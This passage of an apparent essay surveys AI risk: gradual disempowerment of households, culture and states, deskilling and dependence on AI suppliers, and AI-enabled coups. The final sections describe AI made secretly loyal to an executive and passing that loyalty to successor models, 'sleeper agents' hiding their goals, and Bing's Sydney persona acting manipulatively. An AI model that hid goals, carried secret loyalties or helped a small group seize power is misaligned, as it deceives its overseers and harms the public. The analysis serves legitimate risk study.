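| Households' share of the economy | 60% | about 11% |

Households have nearly twice as much as before, but almost nine-tenths of the economy now goes elsewhere. Companies that once made most of their money by pleasing customers may find it more profitable to build computing centres for other automated companies.

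The example leaves out what households earned from property at the start. Some of the original 40 that did not go to wages would have reached households as rent, interest and dividends. If all of it did, their income would rise only from 100 to 109, and their share of the economy would fall from 100% to about 11%.

The result also depends on households receiving a tenth of the 990. If they received a twentieth, they would have 59.5, slightly less than they used to earn from wages alone. Most of their income would depend on tax policy and on who owns the machines, and they could not raise it by threatening to stop work. Incomes would also vary between households. A family with no investments, in a country that makes no payments, would have only its share of the 10.

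Absolute disempowerment could follow if some necessity became scarce. Suppose households originally spend 30 of their income of 60 on food, housing and energy. Data centres and robot factories also need land and energy, and if their demand quadrupled the price of these necessities, households would need 120 and have only 109, even if entertainment had become almost free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

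Duvenaud expects such scarcity to come late, after the economy has doubled many times and people have perhaps enjoyed a long period of luxury. He imagines others will then see a small human community on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds. This prediction is much less certain than the predicted fall in people's share. Households with 11% of a huge economy could buy land before it became scarce, and governments could set some aside for them. People would be left without enough to live on only if both property rights and politics failed.

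### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory of evolution to culture, as Hendrycks does to AI systems. Beliefs, stories and customs compete for attention, and those that people repeat survive. A good recipe spreads because it helps those who use it, while other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But all of them have needed human minds to survive, so a custom that ruined the community practising it tended to disappear with that community. This limit is loose, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide.

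If AI systems also wrote, chose and passed on much of a society's culture, an idea could keep spreading while harming most of the people it reached. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that developers used to train later models. Even models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can last because models reproduce it easily. But Sydney spread mostly through people who found it interesting, so the example is weak evidence that a culture could do without people.

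People would have good reasons to let AI into their cultural life, since it can offer patience and affection that other people often lack the time to give. Human culture would not have to fade, either. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states around them. This loss of influence could also begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

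Losses are harder to identify in culture than in the economy, because culture shapes what people want. Someone who grows up with AI companions may prefer them, and it is unclear by whose standards that would count as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely determines preferences, but argue that one can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for the people who live with it.

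### The state and the comparison with oil

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more inclusive and responsive. Duvenaud goes further, arguing that liberal democracy came from competition between states rather than from moral progress. In his account, countries that educated their people and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. If he is right, the same competition could work against democracy once educated citizens no longer give a country an advantage.

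AI could weaken this need in several ways. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with autonomous weapons would need fewer of them. Better surveillance could also let it stop a protest before it started. If officials drafted laws with AI, the laws might become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work, which AI would also reduce.

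In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare revenue from AI with revenue from oil. Many countries with valuable natural resources have higher poverty and slower growth than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One reason is that a government that can sell oil depends little on its citizens for money. It gains little from schools or small businesses, so it may invest just enough to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn most of their money from AI to lose interest in people in the same way.

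However, oil states differ widely in how much their people benefit. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each spent decades under a single autocrat, and both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

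These cases show that revenue without taxpayers makes neglect easier but not inevitable. They are fairly encouraging for countries that are well governed now, since they would start in Norway's position. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well run as Norway. They also think AI would create stronger incentives than oil does, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to work the wells and guard the palace. A government with AI might not have to fear the kind of revolt that helped Omanis.

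The two cases also differ in who buys the product. An oil state sells to foreigners with money to spend, but if AI left most people everywhere without an income, it is not obvious who would buy what AI produced. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and rich owners would trade with each other in land, energy and computing power. These owners could all be human, at least for a while, so the intelligence curse could leave a small group of people with enormous power while everyone else lost theirs.

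Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI raised the company tax share towards those levels, governments would have less financial reason to care about their citizens' work. They might still care for other reasons, as Norway's government does.

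### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence each other in harmful directions as easily as they can keep each other in check. If companies stop paying wages, the state can tax them and pay everyone an income, and if the state neglects people, voters can replace the government. But companies that profit from replacing workers could also use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and then use the friendlier laws to grow richer.

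A remedy in one system can also strain another. Citizens who live on state payments no longer support the government through their taxes, and the government can threaten to cut them off. Duvenaud adds that politics would become more bitter, because groups that produce nothing could gain only by taking a larger share of a fixed budget from each other. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need more power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control would guard against an overbearing state, but any influence AI had on voters' beliefs would then have more effect on what the government does.

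In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal account of debates about the paper, Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game, in which a trickster keeps moving a pea between cups. People who hear that workers will lose economic power say the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state might stop caring, they say that democracy or culture will prevent it. He finds each answer reasonable on its own, but thinks each relies on another system that will be losing its need for people at the same time.

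This is a good reason not to count the same safeguard twice, but it does not show that the safeguards will all fail together, since recovery can also spread between systems. The tobacco industry lost much of its influence in many countries after medical research changed public opinion and governments restricted advertising and smoking in public. The correction took decades, and millions of people died from smoking in the meantime, but it succeeded even though the industry was rich and determined to stop it. However, people kept their votes and their economic importance throughout, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

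### Catastrophe by accumulation

Another gradual account begins with problems most people would not call existential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. That shock may be modest, just as one power station's failure can black out a region when the grid is already under strain.

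Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals get into homes through connected refrigerators and mirrors, and use networks of such devices to attack power grids. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a population that trusts no source of information will struggle to agree on how to help the unemployed.

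The account connects two debates whose participants often see each other as rivals. Geoffrey Hinton has said that AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns are not "existentially serious" in the way his own are. Kasirzadeh argues that fraud, discrimination and surveillance could add up to an existential risk, so reducing them would also reduce that risk.

Kasirzadeh's mechanism ends in a collapse, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with factories and governments running smoothly for purposes that have little to do with people. An economy that still depends on human workers can collapse, so Kasirzadeh's mechanism also does not require institutions to stop needing people. The claim that society could not recover is the hardest part of the argument to support. Many societies have survived wars and depressions that struck several institutions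 at once, and Kasirzadeh would have to show why accumulated damage from AI would be different.

### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, harm also provokes opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Future protests might be better organised than the early ones, because many of the workers at risk are now highly skilled professionals.

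People also respond to what they expect to happen. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. A prediction about AI can instead prevent what it describes, because people who fear losing their influence may act while they still have it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, perhaps before the technology has reached any threshold.

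These reactions may differ, because people interpret the same technology differently. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or freedom to it. Children who grow up with AI carers might become attached to them or rebel against them. Countries would also diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore expects many branching paths and thinks a smooth, worldwide slide is unlikely.

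He is right that neither account gives resistance much of a role, but he slightly overstates the problem when he says they contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, though mainly to argue that a government with advanced AI could suppress it. Their answer to the point about differences between countries is that if some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

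Jedlička's own examples suggest that resistance is most likely to work while institutions still depend on the people resisting. Breaking looms did not save the textile workers' trade, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. The screenwriters were able to win limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed scripts. Success therefore probably depends on whether enough people object before institutions stop needing them. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

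### Whether voters and owners could correct course

Perhaps no revolt would be necessary. People could notice the problem and deal with it through elections, or as the owners of the machines.

Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge. But he thinks any party that won would be unable to keep that promise, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind others. Voters would choose someone new each time and be disappointed. He also expects governments to tolerate less protest. They can put up with people who block roads while most of the population is at work, but perhaps not if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do.

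Competition between states has rarely been so strict. Rich countries have had very different taxes, working hours and welfare systems for decades, and the more generous ones have not disappeared. Duvenaud's argument holds only if AI makes the penalty for falling behind much larger. This is most believable for armies, where a weaker country can lose everything, and less believable for hospitals or schools.

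Cowen expects a decentralised future in which many people own AI and check each other's power. He notes that developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply. He writes that a single person has always been nearly helpless against everyone else combined, but that the rest of society hardly ever combines against one person. He finds no argument in the paper that AI systems would combine against humans.

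Mowshowitz replies that the argument requires only that humans fail to coordinate against pressures that act on each of them separately, not that AI systems collude. He adds a premise he thinks the paper leaves unstated, that owners will lose practical control of their AI systems. Owners who approve every decision will fall behind, so hands-off owners will eventually hold most of the wealth and make few of the decisions.

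Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution to show that ownership may not be enough. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, and many knew the new entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings also once held absolute power and later became figureheads.

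The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The aristocrats lost their dominance but did not starve. People who own shares today receive dividends from companies they neither run nor understand. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep a small income from the machine economy forever. He worries that they would depend on others continuing to respect their property when they had nothing else to offer.

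Sienicki and Sienicki point out that losing influence would be an existential catastrophe only if people had no realistic way of restoring it. Countries have recovered democracy after long dictatorships, which suggests this condition is hard to meet. But those dictators needed soldiers and workers who could eventually turn against them, so the recoveries are weaker evidence about a government that needs neither.

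Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene. They would start by measuring the problem, such as by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support human work, and developing AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. They also don't think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough, though some alignment researchers disagree.

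Any correction also depends on people still being able to make it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes an extension of the argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), in which people hand more decisions to AI because AI decides faster. With less practice, they get worse at the work, which gives them another reason to delegate. Eventually they can no longer resist effectively, even if they still have the legal right to take the decisions back.

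## The case that the danger lies in dependence on automated systems

People can lose the ability to take over a decision from an automated system even while everyone wants them to keep it. A hospital might have doctors check an AI system's findings and give them the final say, then discover when the system breaks down that the doctors can no longer do the work without it. This can happen even if the machine isn't hostile and the institution still needs people. Sridharan, a corporate adviser, argues in The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* that surrendered judgement may be the more immediate danger. Someone who can't follow a system's reasoning, or can't step in quickly enough, may remain legally responsible for decisions they have little control over.

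Dependence can develop in three ways. People may lose a skill, or never learn it, because a system does the work. They may still have the skill but accept whatever the system suggests. Or they may rely on a supplier whose product can fail or disappear. Avoiding one kind of dependence doesn't prevent the others. For example, a bank that runs its own model doesn't rely on a supplier for it, but its loan officers may still lose the ability to assess borrowers themselves.

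### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken the people who supervise it. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operators with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

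Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do so in an emergency. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on skills that their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have.

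Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions.

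The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how these problems can combine. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Automation has helped make flying much safer overall, so the crash is a reason to train pilots for rare emergencies rather than to remove autopilots.

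Bainbridge proposed similar remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, although simulators can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. A company under competitive pressure will find that spending hard to defend, since it may seem to bring no benefit for years.

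### Do doctors lose skills?

AI has extended this problem to work that used to depend entirely on expert judgement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, told Fortune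 (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

The clinics' patients and workload had also changed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out almost twice as many examinations, counting those with AI. These changes could explain part of the fall, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The clinics that had started with the highest detection rates saw the largest falls, as would be expected if those high rates had partly been luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

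One result in the study supports this warning. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so the result suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

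| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary, more like a lapse of attention than a forgotten skill.

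The Norwegian study can't settle the question. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to get worse. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The others were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Even a real loss might not leave patients worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises 8.1 points when doctors use AI and falls 6 points when they don't, patients gain overall as long as doctors use it in more than about 43% of examinations. But the doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse without AI because they were using it on other patients. If so, AI might raise detection only from 22.4% to 30.5%, about 2 points above the rate before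 doctors began using it. Patients would then gain only if doctors used AI in more than about 74% of examinations.

### Skills that people never learn

Experienced doctors learned their skill before AI arrived, but beginners may not learn it at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in an experiment for Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools new to all of them. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

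The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need if their job is to check AI-written code.

The programmers who used AI differed greatly in how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

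| How people used the assistant | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then worked to understand it | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over the work, and scored far better. With 26 people spread over six patterns of use, though, each average comes from a handful of programmers. They also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

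The experiment gave participants at most 35 minutes for both tasks and quizzed them immediately afterwards. It shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but not that they would still lack the skill after a year in the job. It also used an older chat assistant. Current agents can do far more of the work alone, which gives beginners less practice but may also reduce their need for it.

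Longer-term evidence is starting to appear. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Because users can produce AI-assisted work of the same quality whether or not they are learning from it, Yao checked which of them qualified for two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with these competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. Yao did not assign users to a way of working, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. It does suggest that employers and universities could sometimes test people without AI as a simple safeguard.

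### Surrendered judgement

People who still have a skill may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when other evidence should have led to a different decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in how to use AI. Sánchez considers this evidence limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

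Doctors can also make too little use of AI. In one randomised trial, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Telling those doctors to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped. Trust in AI is often reasonable. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. People need to be able to recognise the cases in which AI is wrong, which can be hard to tell from the rest.

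A later examination can show whether a doctor missed a cancer, but it is much harder to tell whether someone was right to leave a partner because a chatbot called the partner toxic. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, studies how often people hand over judgements of this kind. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone who cares about a local forest, for instance, might have AI write a letter to the planning authority and send it without noticing that it doesn't express their view.

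Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. Because a conversation rarely reveals what a person values, they mainly rated its potential to disempower someone. A severe case might be Claude confirming a user's delusion of persecution, or a user leaving decisions in many parts of life to Claude. Severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential for the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily.

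The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and were distressed about reaching their message limit. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Clear signs of actual harm were rarer than potential harm, but the researchers could only count harm that users mentioned in the same conversation.

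Disempowerment potential seems to be rising. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase took months, so the models can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, because better models make fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

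Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general, though they were less positive when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Training models to please people in the moment could therefore teach the models to encourage dependence. The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the one the preference model rated highest. This neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering answers by much.

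These figures are a reason for concern about a small share of users, but they don't show that people in general are losing their judgement. The study also doesn't compare outcomes with and without AI. Without AI, some of the same people might have taken worse advice from a friend or an astrologer.

### When a supplier disappears

An organisation with skilled and sceptical staff can still depend on a supplier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

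The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at the same time. Running sessions began to fail, while new requests quietly went to a fallback. The consultancy Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A quiet replacement keeps a service running, but its users may not realise that a different model is making the decisions.

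Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still had to wait. Mythos 5 had come back only for some American organisations.

The withdrawal probably did little damage. Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that most companies had not yet built the new models into their products. They could also go back to the models they had used the week before. The episode is therefore good evidence of how suddenly a supplier can disappear, but not of what would happen if companies had relied on it for years.

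Forrester, a consultancy, recommends software that can switch between suppliers, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every task that depends on a particular model. The list has to include products bought from other companies, because a company that has never dealt with Anthropic may use a tool that runs on Claude. Forrester argues that moving to a European or Chinese supplier would not solve the problem, because European and Chinese governments can impose controls too.

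A failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, shows what happens when customers have had years to become dependent. On 20 October 2025, two automatic processes in its northern Virginia data centres tried to update the same address record and left it blank, so other programs couldn't find a database that much of the system relied on. The automation couldn't repair the mistake, so engineers fixed it by hand. They restored the database within about three hours, but the backlog kept some services from working normally for most of the day. The failure disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks, many of whose users had probably never heard of the data centres in Virginia.

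### Why organisations that share a model fail together

Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans misses one tumour in a hundred, and a patient gets a second opinion at another hospital. If the second hospital uses a different system that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, the chance that both miss the tumour is one in 10,000. If it uses the same system in the same way, the chance is still about one in a hundred. The second hospital is equally accurate in both cases, but when it shares the first hospital's system, its opinion is almost worthless as a check.

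Breakdowns work in a similar way. If ten hospitals each run their own system and each system is down on one day in a hundred, a patient can nearly always go elsewhere. If all ten depend on one supplier with the same record, each hospital loses its system just as often, but they all lose it on the same day. A supplier more reliable than any of the ten separate systems would reduce the total number of failures, but each of its failures would still leave all ten hospitals without a system at once.

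Using different models helps less than these figures suggest, because their failures are partly correlated. Developers train them on much of the same text, and competing suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Also, if a major supplier went down, its customers would all turn to the remaining suppliers within hours, and those might not have enough chips to serve everybody.

Sharing a model also has advantages. A large supplier can afford better security and more testing than a small hospital, and it can correct a mistake for every customer at once. The argument for variety is therefore strongest where simultaneous failures would do much more harm than the same number of failures at different times, as in banking, power supply and emergency medicine.

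### Calculators, satellite navigation and electricity

People already depend on many machines without disaster. Few adults could do long division quickly, and it hardly matters. *Who's in Charge?* itself says that a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to act on their own values. Specialisation has the same effect without any machines, since most people in rich countries couldn't grow enough food to live on.

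This objection defeats the claim that dependence is dangerous in itself. Whether it also covers AI depends on why the earlier cases are safe.

| Technology | What depends on it | What people can fall back on | How people notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Arithmetic | Another calculator, or paper | A rough estimate exposes large mistakes |
| Satellite navigation | Travel, shipping, the timing of some networks | Maps, road signs, other countries' satellites | The road or coast usually looks wrong |
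| Electricity | Almost everything | Generators, batteries, engineers who can restart the grid | The lights go out |
| AI in late 2026 | A growing share of mental work | Other models, and people who still have the skills | Often only by checking, because wrong answers can read as well as right ones |

Electricity is the best comparison, since modern life depends on it more than on any AI system. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, card payments failed and traffic lights went dark. Hospitals switched to generators, and grid operators restored nearly all supply by the next morning. They could do this because everyone knew at once that the power had failed and people had planned for blackouts for decades. Society has made deep dependence on electricity fairly safe by paying for backups and training that it rarely uses.

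### What would make dependence catastrophic

An AI failure could threaten a whole society only if dependence on AI were broad. If radiologists alone relied on it, a failure would cause deaths but leave everyone else able to help. The danger would be much greater if hospitals, banks, power companies and the suppliers who repair their systems all relied on the same few models.

Widespread use of a system would not be enough to create this danger if people could still manage without it for a while, for example by switching to another model or having enough staff to do the essential work by hand. The ability to work by hand can disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up, as experts retire and their successors learn less. The evidence for this is still limited. The best study of programmers measured what they had learned in about half an hour, and the two studies of doctors have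 conflicting results.

Mistakes that nobody notices may be worse than a sudden breakdown, because they can accumulate for years. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed its declining accuracy. Bainbridge saw the same danger in industrial plants, where automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

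The three kinds of dependence make one another worse. When a few suppliers serve everyone, a single mistake can spread widely. If people have also stopped questioning the system, the mistake lasts longer, and by the time they discover it they may have lost the skills to work without the system. No failure so far has combined all three. Customers noticed the withdrawal of Fable 5 at once and had other models to use, and the failure at Amazon was over within a day.

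Other AI systems could provide much of the protection. A second model can check the first and take over if it fails, and it doesn't lose its skills through lack of practice. This works as long as the two models have different weaknesses and don't share a supplier. But if people can no longer judge the work themselves, they can't tell which model is right when the two disagree, or whether both are wrong. Anthropic gives a similar reason for studying how programmers learn, saying that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high.

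An organisation can find out how dependent it is by switching its AI off for a day, just as hospitals test their generators. The bank with no loan officers could ask some of its remaining staff to decide a sample of applications by hand, then compare their decisions with the agent's. If the staff can't do this, the bank learns it while the agent is still working and there is time to train them.

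## The case that the danger lies in who holds AI capability

Even a country whose people can still work without AI could be in danger from someone with much better AI than everyone else. Some writers fear that a president, a general or the head of an AI company will seize power using AI that nobody else has. Others fear that millions of people will get AI that could help them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Both groups think the main question is who holds AI capability, but they would redistribute it in opposite directions, because keeping the most capable systems in a few hands makes it easier to seize power and releasing them to everyone makes mass destruction easier.

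### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of the danger of too few people controlling AI capability. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and examines what one ambitious person could do with AI that can replace them all. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect institutions to stop depending on people gradually, without anyone planning it.

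An AI workforce could be openly loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems close. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey his orders. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. The leader may not be planning a coup at this point. Any leader finds obedient subordinates useful, and the temptation to misuse them can come later.

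AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought argues that the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has replaced the human researchers with obedient AI. The executive could order these systems to make the next model secretly loyal, that model would do the same to its successor, and eventually an army would buy one of the later models. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. Putting it into a major model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would have noticed, but there would be no human colleagues to notice if AI did the research.

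A small group could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading voters and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect fewer companies to be able to afford the largest training runs, and the first company to automate its research may pull far ahead of the others. Because these capabilities are dangerous, each company has reason to restrict access internally, but a chief executive or head of state can demand an exemption. That person might then hack an army's robots, or secretly build drones in automated factories where no worker could raise the alarm.

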